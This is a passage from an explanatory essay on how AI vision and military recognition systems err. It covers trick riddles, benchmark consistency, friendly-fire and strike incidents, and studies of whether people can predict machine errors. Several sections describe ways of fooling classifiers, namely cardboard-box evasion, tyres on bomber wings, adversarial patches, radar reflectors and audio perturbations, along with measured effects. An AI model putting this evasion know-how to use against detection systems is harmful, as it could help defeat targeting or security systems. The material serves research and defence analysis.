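Models can also give the expected answer to questions that have no picture. In a riddle from *Decoding Stumpers* (2023), a father dies in a traffic accident and his son goes to hospital, where the surgeon cries out that the boy is "my son". The usual solution is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The riddle works on people because many assume that a surgeon is a man.

In an altered version, the text states that the surgeon is the boy's father, and the question is who the surgeon is. Chat models have often answered "the mother", which is the answer to the original riddle but contradicts the altered text. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) pairs 30 riddles with versions that need no clever solution. In one of the originals, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that Sunday is the horse's name. In the altered version,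 he rides out on Monday, as expected after a one-night stay.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy and found that models of late 2026 still make this kind of error. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the one given, or had accepted a false premise. That is less than 1% of all answers, but many of the questions gave no opportunity for this error. People make this error too. When one question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people who tried it named a real treaty.

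### Ten years of fewer errors

Altered pictures and trick questions test models where they are weakest, so they can hide how much models have improved at reading ordinary scenes. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) compared nine models from 2017 to 2025, the latest being GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. They used 100 everyday photographs and 100 film frames that showed complicated behaviour, such as people fleeing a fire. Twenty people described each picture, and another 50 chose the best description, which became the standard for judging the models.

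The researchers looked for five kinds of error:

- Missing an important object, such as a torch in someone's hand
- Recognising an object as the wrong thing, as when an early model took a doorway for a mirror
- Inventing an object, such as a frisbee that was not in the picture
- Recognising an important object but leaving it out of the description
- Relying on different parts of the picture from the parts people rely on

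The first four had almost disappeared in the newer models, whose descriptions came close to the best human ones even for the film frames. The models may have seen those films in training, but they did about as well on 100 pictures that had never been online. But the 2023 version of Gemini mistook a lamp on a wall for a second gun, an error that could be serious in a military setting.

Only the fifth kind of error remained common. To measure it, Murlidaran and Eckstein covered a third of each picture at a time and checked how much the description changed. They counted an error when the model's pattern of changes was much less similar to people's patterns than those were to one another. This measure is noisy because each picture had only three covered versions, so some of the errors may be due to chance. These errors also affected the descriptions less than the other kinds did.

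This improvement is consistent with the results for five-legged dogs. Film frames and everyday photographs mostly show what one would expect, so a model that relies on expectation will usually be right. A test on typical scenes contains few pictures with something unusual in them, and those are the ones needed to tell whether a model is looking or guessing.

### Right once, or right sixteen times?

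Kelly and colleagues tested consistency as well as accuracy. Their 544 questions form 136 groups of four close variants, which may differ, for example, in how the objects to be counted are arranged. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then asked how often a model would get all four variants in a group right four times each, which requires 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

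The fall from an average of about 97% on a single try to 86% would have been larger if the errors had come at random. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. With independent errors, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 70% of the groups (0.978^16). It got them all right in 92.4%, because it tended to fail the same few questions every time. Yet failing one question was only weak evidence that a model would fail a close variant. When one of the top 12 models failed anywhere in a group, it had usually failed just one of the four variants, and different models often failed the same one. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, but few failed the other three variants.

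Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). A separate AI model sorted the errors into these categories, and when a second model repeated the sorting, it produced nearly the same share for visual perception. More reasoning helped much less with pictures than with other problems. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict 16-answer score by 42 points on mathematical and step-by-step tasks but by only 3 on visual ones.

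People did best on questions about pictures and worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures, while the models did the reverse. Across 19 narrower types of task, those that people found easier tended to be harder for the models (the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64). Part of this contrast may arise because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong.

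Individual people were less accurate overall than the best models were on a single try, answering 90.8% of the original questions in the final groups correctly. They did not answer each question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. If their errors were independent, people would get four such questions right in a row about 68% of the time.

Visual errors are also becoming rarer. The strict score on the visual questions rose from 74% for GPT-6 Astra to 90% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Gideoni and colleagues may be right that size alone will not fix the mismatch between pictures and words, but something in the newer model has reduced the errors.

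These results weaken the contrast between alien machines and context-driven people, but don't remove it. When a model reports four legs on a five-legged dog, the cause is humanlike, because the model gave too much weight to what is usually true. The content of the error is humanlike too, since the answer is off by only one. But the conditions in which it occurs are alien. Context misleads people mostly when their attention is elsewhere or the view is poor or brief, as it was for the students who saw altered playing cards for a fraction of a second. It can mislead a model even when the picture is sharp, the question is direct and the model has time to reason.

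### Pictures read together with intelligence reports

A vision-language model can make the same errors as people and add others of its own. If one had received the drone video from Kabul together with the reports of an attack in a white Corolla, it might have taken the careful loading of the car as a sign of explosives, as the analysts did. It might also have made mistakes that a person with a clear view would seldom make, such as miscounting the people in the courtyard or putting someone on the wrong side of the gate.

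It is unclear how strongly an intelligence report would sway such a model. In the experiments, the misleading expectation mostly came from training, whereas a report would introduce a new one during use. Adding a few words to pictures or questions raised or lowered accuracy by only a few points, but a long and detailed report might have more influence. A system might also fail in the opposite way. Like the model that described a pizza without naming it, it might describe a new type of launcher correctly but fail to connect it with the launcher named in the report.

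Agreement between an analyst and a model would also be weaker evidence than it seems if both had read the same report. Suppose that a car has a 20% chance of being a threat, or odds of 1 to 4, and that such a report is four times as likely if the car is a threat as if it is not. The report then makes the odds even. If the model answers "threat" only because of the report, but a commander counts its answer as separate evidence of the same strength, the commander's estimate rises to 4 to 1, or 80%, with no new information about the car. The model's agreement would be stronger evidence if it had seen only the video.

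## What errors have military recognition systems made?

Armed forces rarely publish their recognition systems' mistakes. The public record consists of a few tests that officers and writers have described, some tricks visible in satellite pictures, and several shootdowns and strikes that led to inquiries.

The recorded failures could have four kinds of cause. First, an enemy can change the input in a way that nobody would notice. Second, an enemy can use a trick that anyone could see. Third, the system can encounter conditions that its training data did not cover, which is called distribution shift. Fourth, the people and machines can start from a false belief or an outdated record, in which case the system may read its input correctly and still help kill the wrong people. Some cases have more than one of these causes.

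### A missile from a new angle

The best-known figures concern an experimental target recogniser that the US Air Force had tested by 2021. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described the test in remarks reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor that looked from an angle for a single surface-to-surface missile, then from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right about 25% of the time, although its confidence implied 90% accuracy. Simpson blamed the people who had chosen the training data.

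This is distribution shift, and the program's confidence scores do not guard against it. The scores come from the same training as the labels, and ordinary training does not make a program lower its scores for unfamiliar views. A commander who trusted the 90% figure would have gotten about 75 wrong answers in every 100 instead of the expected 10 or so.

Simpson did not say how many images the test used or what the wrong answers were. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result does not show which change caused the errors. It is also hard to say how alien the errors were. An analyst who knew the missile would probably recognise it from above in a clear picture, but might also fail with radar or infrared data. The gap between accuracy and confidence looks stranger, though people can also be very sure and wrong, as the crew of the Vincennes was.

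More varied training data would help, but armed forces struggle to get it. They may have plenty of overhead footage but almost nothing from other angles, and pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles are much scarcer than pictures of pedestrians. So developers increasingly generate artificial training images from the real ones they have.

Other failures are public only because someone showed them by accident. In October 2020 an executive of a military sensor company presented a video of a targeting program that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the video, the program marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets, according to Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*. The cause is unknown. If the footage was clear, almost no person would have made that mistake.

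### Boxes, tyres and paint

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days improving a robot's ability to detect people, using a team of US Marines as subjects. Eight Marines then put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and giggled the whole way, and another walked up hidden behind fir branches. Business Insider and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retell the story from *Four Battlegrounds*, by the former Pentagon analyst Paul Scharre.

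HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* points out that the detector had learned from people walking. The Marines thus created a distribution shift on purpose, with tricks that anyone could see. A human sentry would have caught them, but partly by reasoning, since a single picture of a box on a road shows no person. The sentry would notice that the box had moved, wonder why, and guess that someone was inside. The detector only had to find people-shaped patterns, and the box covered them.

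Scharre heard this anecdote from Phil Root, a DARPA official. It shows that the detector could fail badly, but we can't tell how often it did because nobody has published the robot's detection rate for people walking normally.

Russia has tried similar tricks in war. In the autumn of 2023, after many Ukrainian drone attacks, satellite pictures showed car tyres covering the wings of Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at the Engels-2 air base. Around that time, Ukraine had begun using missiles with *image-matching seekers*, which compare the view ahead with stored pictures of the target. Discussing the tyres at a public event in 2024, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models struggle to recognise a plane from above when there are tyres on its wings.

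The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treats these remarks as official confirmation of Russia's purpose. Moore's quoted words support only the claim that tyres can cause trouble for vision models in general. They don't show that any weapon missed a bomber because of tyres. The same outlet's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* (2023) had said that nobody knew how well the tactic worked. Tyres might also disguise an aircraft's heat pattern, which would affect an infrared seeker whether or not it used a trained classifier, and some observers thought the tyres were simply crude armour.

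If the tyres do work, the resulting error is alien in that a person would immediately recognise a bomber with tyres on it. But it is easy to understand why the system makes this error, since stored pictures of bombers have no tyres in them.

Russia has painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at its air bases, made a fake submarine at a naval base and repainted warships of its Black Sea fleet. A good decoy of this kind could fool a hurried analyst as well as a missile's seeker, so attacking one would not necessarily be an alien error.

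Ukraine now has weapons that these tricks might affect. In June 2025, its drones struck Russian bombers on their airfields in Operation Spider's Web. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) cites reports that Ukraine had used old Russian aircraft in museums as training data, so that the drones would hit the planes' weak spots. The AI in such drones often consists of simple algorithms trained on very narrow data, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web Shows Future Drone Warfare*. Museum aircraft presumably have no tyres on their wings, so a program trained on them could well have trouble with wings that are covered.

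There seems to be no well-documented public case from Ukraine of a decoy or paint deceiving a drone's machine vision. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because video of a drone hitting a wooden gun looks the same whether a pilot or a program chose the target, and a drone that flies past a disguised vehicle may have lost its radio link or run out of battery.

### Can a printed pattern hide a vehicle?

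An enemy might do better with an *adversarial patch* than with improvised tyres and boxes. Such a patch is a printed pattern computed to disrupt a particular kind of program, much like the markings on the toy turtle. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) tested this for the research organisation RAND in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. They imagined a US force that uses AI to search camera footage, radar images and intercepted signals for a valuable enemy vehicle, and asked how the enemy could hide it.

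The first test used edited image files. A simple network classified 73% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. An attacker who knew all its weights reduced that to 8%. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data, and had to build a substitute network, still reduced it to 18%. Keeping the network secret therefore gave little protection in this small test. But an enemy can edit the image files only after breaking into the computers that carry them, and an enemy with that access can do more damage in other ways than by fooling a classifier.

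For the physical test, a professional drone photographer filmed a Jeep driving around a remote property with buildings, dense foliage and open desert, from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The researchers used three *object detectors*, which find and label the things in a picture, and gave the attacker complete knowledge of all three. When they added the patches to the footage digitally, detection fell almost to zero. Printed patches had much less effect. From about 100 feet (30 metres), they could make a detector register the Jeep as two separate objects, but above roughly that height they stopped working because the camera no longer captured the pattern clearly.

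One of the three detectors often labelled the Jeep a building even when there was no patch on it. None of the detectors had a "Jeep" class, and two had not been designed for desert scenes. All three still detected the vehicle in most frames, whatever label they gave it. Ordinary distribution shift thus caused a stranger error than many attackers would aim for.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that patches against high-flying aircraft might need to be as large as football fields, which is too large for a moving vehicle. They also calculated that if a patch works in 99% of video frames and the camera records 30 frames a second, the detector still finds the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average. They thought a good tracking program could follow a vehicle from so few sightings. But a patch that works from one angle will probably keep working until the angle changes, so the sightings could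 come in bursts with long gaps between them.

The height limit matters less for a small attack drone that flies up to its target. But at 25 metres per second, such a drone covers the last 30 metres in 1.2 seconds, and it is usually already aimed when it gets that close. A patch that worked only within that distance would have very little time to protect the vehicle.

The team also considered radar and sound. In simulated radar images, small metal reflectors on top of vehicles lowered a detector's average precision, a score for finding and naming vehicles correctly, from 57% to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random made no difference. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised its score back to 56%. In practice, the reflectors would also appear as bright spots, drawing attention to the place the enemy wanted to hide.

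The audio test compared subtle and crude ways of disrupting a program that identified speakers. The program was right 82% of the time on clean recordings. A computed alteration too faint to hear reduced this to 70%, ordinary static to 56%, and a slight loss of recording quality to 32%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the inventors of the computed alteration designed it to defeat transcription, not speaker recognition. But an enemy who only wants to avoid identification would have little reason to choose the more difficult method.

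RAND judged overall that attacks designed to hide things are "possible in theory but infeasible in most cases". That judgement is based on one vehicle, three detectors and the methods of the time. The study also left out decoys, which try to make a system see something that isn't there. A patch that sets off a false alarm may be easier to use than one that has to hide a vehicle in every frame, because even a few false alarms can waste an analyst's time.

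### The jets that Patriot classified as missiles

In March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both of its crew. The system had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Another Patriot later misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Its operator approved the recommendation to fire without checking it independently, an instance of automation bias, and the pilot died. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* summarises the inquiries into both incidents.

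Patriot tracked objects by radar and classified them by rules that people had written, not by learning from labelled images. A person who looked at a Tornado would never call it a missile, but the battery's crew had only radar data, in which a fast aircraft coming towards the radar can resemble a missile. The error is less alien than it sounds when the system is compared with a person given the same input.

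The crew also had few ways to discover the error. The Tornado's friend-or-foe signal did not reach the battery, either because the transponder failed or because the battery could not receive the signal. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew talked to headquarters through another unit's radio and lacked complete information about the airspace.

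All this stemmed from a false belief about the war. The army had prepared its batteries for heavy missile attacks, which would leave no time for people to check each target. In the first 30 days, however, there were only nine ballistic missile attacks that the Patriots might have had to counter, and 41,000 aircraft flights, nearly all friendly. With so few missiles and so many aircraft, even a low error rate could make most "missile" labels wrong. If the batteries had watched every flight and misclassified only one in 1,000 as a missile, they would have produced 41 false alarms. Combined with alarms for the nine real attacks, that would make 82% of all alarms false. With 900 missile attacks, the same error rate would have made only about 4% of them false.

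The errors therefore came mainly from false context, together with missile classification rules that some aircraft also met. This resembles distribution shift, because what was flying over Iraq differed from what the planners had prepared for. Better recognition of individual missiles would have solved only part of the problem, because so few missiles were in the air that even a small error rate made most alarms wrong.

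### Three jets over Kuwait

Early on 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

Three days after three U.S. F-15Es were shot down in Kuwait, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that the general consensus pointed to a machine, a Kuwaiti Patriot missile system. But The War Zone relates that three people familiar with the first official reports had already told The Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was responsible. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that the fighter may have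 launched three missiles while responding to Iranian drones.

Video of the incident supports the second version. *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) describes unconfirmed but apparently genuine footage of the F/A-18 and an F-15E flying close together. The pilot was therefore probably near enough to see the other aircraft.

Why the pilot fired is still unclear. Both aircraft types carry equipment that automatically exchanges coded friend-or-foe signals, and The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) treats the equipment's failure to prevent the shots as the most important open question. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that a ground controller might have given wrong directions and that the pilot who fired had then "seen what he wanted to see". That would be a context-driven error much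 like the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown, but the former pilot found even this barely plausible. An accident might explain the launch of one missile, but hardly three.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still listed the three jets under friendly fire and gave no cause. Nothing published so far shows that a recognition program misidentified them.

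On 4 December 2026, a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary finding quoted in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). That phrase could describe a mistake by a pilot, a sensor or a program.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 175 people. The school was on the same block as Revolutionary Guards navy buildings, and its building had once been part of their base. A preliminary US inquiry found that Central Command officers had produced the target's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. This account comes from New York Times reporting, summarised in Briefly's *US Military Believes It's Responsible for Missile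 Strike on Iranian School*.

If the account is right, the main cause was an outdated record, and a program that read it perfectly would have passed on the same mistake. Better image recognition would have helped only if someone had applied it to a recent photograph and compared the result with the record. That photograph might have shown a playground or children, or only roofs.

People disagree about how far AI was involved. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir, which makes the Maven software, says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both could be right, because software can display an outdated target exactly as designed, and the speed it makes possible can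 leave people less time to check.

The documents that might settle this remain unpublished. The Pentagon assigned the inquiry to an unnamed general from outside Central Command. Egypt Independent reports that, according to members of Congress, the general submitted a first draft of the report in April and Central Command has held it since. The Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

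### Has anyone seen an invisible attack in war?

No public case from any war shows an enemy defeating a recognition system with a change too faint for people to notice. The documented tricks are large and cheap, and the accidents mostly involve unfamiliar conditions, missing signals and false beliefs.

Faint changes to a real object seldom fool a classifier when distance, light and movement vary. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that adversarial examples from academic research may fail in real operations, and that an attacker with access to the computers will often find an ordinary cyberattack more practical.

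But the lack of reports is weaker evidence of absence here than it would be for a visible trick. Commercial satellites can photograph tyres on a bomber, and a Marine hiding in a box makes a good story. A faint alteration to a video feed would leave nothing to photograph. The side that suffered it might blame the missed target on bad weather or a poor classifier, and the side that carried it out would want to keep it secret so it could use it again.

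Secrecy distorts the rest of the record too. Moore called the tyres an unclassified example, which suggests there are classified ones, and these could be more tyres or something very different. Simpson gave two percentages but not the system's name, the number of images or the wrong labels. Without such details, outsiders cannot calculate an error rate for any military classifier in combat, or count how many of its mistakes a person would also have made. Outsiders also learn far more about accidents that kill allies or many civilians than about a classifier that repeatedly marks the wrong lorry before an analyst deletes the label.

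Sorted by their most likely cause, the cases look like this:

| Case | Most likely cause | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force missile recogniser, reported in 2021 | Distribution shift | Whether the sensor, the angle or the number of missiles mattered most |
| Person and tree marked as identical targets, 2020 | Unknown | How clear the footage was and what the marking meant |
| Marines and the DARPA detector | Visible trick that exploited distribution shift | How well the detector worked on ordinary walkers |
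| Tyres on Russian bombers, from 2023 | Visible trick | Whether they ever misled a weapon |
| Printed patches on a Jeep, RAND test | Visible trick | How newer patches would do against newer detectors |
| Jeep without patches labelled a building, RAND test | Distribution shift | How much the missing "Jeep" class contributed |
| Patriot shootdowns, 2003 | False context, with classification rules that also fitted aircraft | How much each failure contributed |
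| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Possibly false context | Why the pilot fired and why friend-or-foe signals did not prevent it |
| F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, 2026 | Unknown | Whether a person, a sensor or a program made the mistake |
| School in Minab, 2026 | Bad data | What part AI played and why nobody corrected the record |

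## Are machine errors harder to foresee than human ones?

A commander who knows in advance where a recognition system will fail can avoid using it there or have someone check its answers. Even very strange errors can be easy to predict. For example, everyone knows what a pocket calculator can and cannot do, although no person could multiply eight-digit numbers instantly yet be unable to answer the simplest question about the weather.

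### Strange but predictable

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, use the example of a calculator to distinguish two properties of a tool. *Alignment* means that the tool succeeds and fails where its user expects. *Clarity* means that the user is certain about the tool's limits. A tool can have either property without resembling a person. Alignment makes clarity easier to reach, because a user whose expectations are roughly right can generalise from a few examples. But clarity can also come from long experience or from a pattern of failure that is easy to notice.

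Alien errors can be easier to predict than humanlike ones. The wolf classifier's reliance on snow is alien, but anyone who knows about it can predict almost all of the classifier's errors. When a lookout fires on the family's car, everyone understands the error afterwards, but nobody could have said beforehand which lookout would fire on which car.

A user can also be confidently wrong about a tool's limits. So the useful experiments measure how well people predict errors, and there are fewer of them than one might expect.

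### Learning where a machine fails

A system's *error boundary* is the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Two systems with the same accuracy can have very different error boundaries. In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied which boundaries people can learn.

Researchers hired workers online to play a game in which they decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. The workers could not tell by looking. A program named Marvin recommended an answer for each object, and the worker either accepted it or pressed a button that computed the right one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and using the button earned nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only if Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right.

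In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle and on nothing else. No human inspector would have this weakness, but people could learn to expect it. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and began to apply the full rule reliably only after about 45 rounds. Workers earned less when the rule had two parts, such as "red squares and small circles", and generally also when the objects had more features.

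It also mattered how consistently Marvin's errors followed the rule. When Marvin failed on 85% or 70% of the objects the rule covered and on no others, workers still improved with practice. But when it failed on 85% of the objects the rule covered and 15% of those it didn't cover, the share of workers who made the right choice stayed close to 50%. The pay may have made this version especially hard, because even a worker who knew the rule perfectly would have gained only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average by accepting Marvin's answer on an object the rule didn't cover.

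Bansal and colleagues point out that an error boundary can look random simply because the person and the machine use different features. A classifier with alien errors may, for example, depend on a faint texture and fail on exactly the same images every time. An operator who cannot see the texture has no way to find the pattern, and is in much the same position as the workers in the experiment who never got beyond 50%.

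*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with chatbots. A model that is very good on average can still be hard to use well if its reliability changes from one question to the next in ways users cannot infer.

### Can people guess a classifier's wrong answer?

Some patterns look meaningless to people, but a classifier confidently labels them as familiar objects, for example a collection of slanting lines as a baseball. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to "think like a machine" and guess the labels. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 such patterns and chose between the classifier's label and one taken at random from another pattern. They chose the classifier's label 74% of the time. In a harder version, people chose among all 48 labels, and 88% of participants matched the classifier more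 often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition may be a surprisingly reliable guide to machine errors.

The figure of 88% is easy to misread. Someone who matched the classifier on two patterns out of 48 already counted as better than chance, and by the same rule about 45% of blindfolded people would have passed. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, recalculated the results as the average share of images on which people and the classifier agreed:

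| Images | Choices | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless patterns | The classifier's label and a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| The same patterns | The classifier's first and second choices | 61.6% | 50% |
| The same patterns | All 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | Eight images for each label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | Nine digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
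| Photographs with a small altered patch | Two labels | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects, like the toy turtle | Two labels | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 labels, 10% agreement is still about five times the chance rate. Dujmović and colleagues traced this above-chance agreement to two groups of patterns. A few looked like the object in question, such as a chain-link fence. Others had a colour or shape that fitted many of the labels, so people could rule out the rest and guess. On 21 of the 48 patterns, agreement was no better than chance.

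A test of the guessing explanation used ten of the patterns and offered people four labels for each. When the other three labels were random, people agreed with the classifier 49.8% of the time. When the other labels also fitted what people could see, agreement fell to 28.5%, where random guessing would give 25%. For example, one pattern contained a fluorescent orange curve, and the classifier labelled it "volcano"; the other labels that fitted were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. The classifier had chosen among 1,000 labels with more than 99% confidence. People can evidently see some of what the classifier responded to, but not enough to predict its answer.

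But a higher score would not have helped a commander much. The experiments used only images that had already misled a classifier, so they tested whether people could guess what a wrong answer would be, not whether they could tell when one was coming. If a system's only labels are "hostile" and "not hostile", anyone can name the wrong answer, but it is hard to know when to expect it.

### Will this landing fail?

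Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, tested whether people could foresee failures in a video game where a pilot fires small engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. The 119 participants, all students, first played 30 rounds themselves and crashed or missed in about nine out of ten. They then watched the first half to three-quarters of 20 recorded landing attempts by an AI pilot and 20 by a human pilot, and predicted whether each would succeed.

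The researchers had picked the recordings so that both pilots succeeded equally often, but the two flew differently. Human players tend to steady the spacecraft over the centre and then bring it down. The AI pilot, a neural network trained over many games, tended to fly outside the flags and then slide along the ground to the middle.

Participants who knew which pilot was flying foresaw 54.2% of the AI pilot's failures and 65.9% of the human pilot's. Participants who did not know foresaw 57.5% of the AI pilot's failures and 66.2% of the human pilot's. The difference therefore came from how the AI pilot flew, and hardly at all from what people believed about machines.

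A person who always predicts failure will foresee every failure, so these figures alone don't show how well participants could tell failures from successes. Participants who knew the pilot also predicted failure for 38.4% of the AI pilot's successful landings and 30.2% of the human's. They were about 16 percentage points more likely to predict failure when the AI pilot was going to fail than when it was going to succeed, compared with about 36 points for the human pilot. They correctly predicted the outcome of 59% of the AI pilot's landings and 68% of the human's. Since 60% of the landings succeeded, someone who always answered "success" would have done slightly better than participants did on the AI pilot's landings.

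The participants did not notice this. When Kandul and colleagues asked them how many landings they had predicted correctly, they gave about the same number for both pilots. The better players thought they had predicted better than the others, but they hadn't. If this carries over to the armed forces, skilled analysts promoted to supervise a recognition program would be more confident than other analysts that they could predict its errors, but no better at predicting them.

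The experiment's result may not carry over to other settings, because it used one game and one AI pilot, and nobody told the students after each landing whether they had been right. The workers in the assembly-line game learned Marvin's weakness because every mistake cost them money at once. With the same feedback, the students might soon have learned that a spacecraft sliding in from the side often lands safely. In war, such feedback is often slow or missing, since a missile can destroy the evidence of what its target was.

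### People judge machines by themselves

People can predict another person's errors by starting from their own. Xu and colleagues found that one person's error on a distorted image predicted another person's answer better than it predicted any model's. The difference can be large. Suppose that two people and a classifier each get 80% of a set of pictures right, with an error consistency of 0.33 between the people and 0.07 between a person and the classifier. These are roughly the values for the pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. When one person gets a picture wrong, the chance that the other person does too rises from 20% to about 46%, while the chance that the classifier does rises only to about 26%. An analyst's own trouble with a picture is therefore some guide to whether colleagues will misread it, but very little guide to whether the classifier will.

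People apply this method to machines anyway. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this "human projection". They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to the 2023 version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and its results hardly depended on how hard people found the problem. Other participants then predicted how well people and ChatGPT would do on the problems. For every 10-percentage-point drop in the share of people who solved a problem, they lowered their prediction by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They therefore expected ChatGPT to be less affected than people by what people find hard, but still far more affected than it was.

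Projection also affected what people learned from examples. Their opinion of ChatGPT fell more when it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and rose more when it solved a hard problem than an easy one. This makes sense when judging people, because someone who can solve hard equations can nearly always add. But if people judge a recognition system the same way, a program that finds a camouflaged tank no analyst could see will also gain their trust on plain scenes, where it may have no such advantage.

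Dreyfuss and Raux tested how much this could harm people's decisions. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either people or an AI. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. After seeing all 60 results, participants made a final choice of who should get each kind of problem. The best choice was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants gave it both kinds, compared with 15% when the same AI was presented as a plain "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but presenting a machine as humanlike seems to make people misjudge where it will fail.

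The same habit can make people reject a good system. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents and expecting parents some wrong answers from a real parenting chatbot, most of whose answers were very useful. The wrong answers were all equally useless, but some were further off the subject than others. When the question is which brand of car seat to buy, people can understand a mistaken answer about where to install the seat, but not one about baby food. Of those who saw the odder answers, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others.

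Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the same habit across many more subjects. They collected 18,972 cases in which someone estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it answered another question, and could then change the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people saw no connection and kept their estimates. When they did see a connection, it could mislead them. For example, after seeing a model keep track of which position each football player had swapped to, people expected it to solve a nearly identical puzzle, but the model got it wrong.

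Vafa and colleagues then trained a small program to imitate these judgements and used it to estimate how well people's expectations would fit eight models. Expectations fitted GPT-4, the most capable model, best when a user was willing to rely on a model that seemed more than 50% likely to be right, but worst when the user insisted on 99%. This is probably because a capable model gives people more reason for confidence, including on questions where it fails. But the differences in the cautious case were very small (GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best of the others scored 0.392), and they come from simulated users who had seen only one answer.

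People also seem to start out expecting machines' abilities to be more even than they are. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports a quiz experiment with 203 people. Participants who had no information about their partner's results expected an AI to get 3 more questions out of 12 right than they did themselves, and another person to get 0.8 more. They also expected the AI's results to vary less between subjects such as art history and video games. Feedback corrected most of the error within four to six rounds, but even after 16 rounds, participants rated a strong AI about 0.6 questions above a person with similar results.

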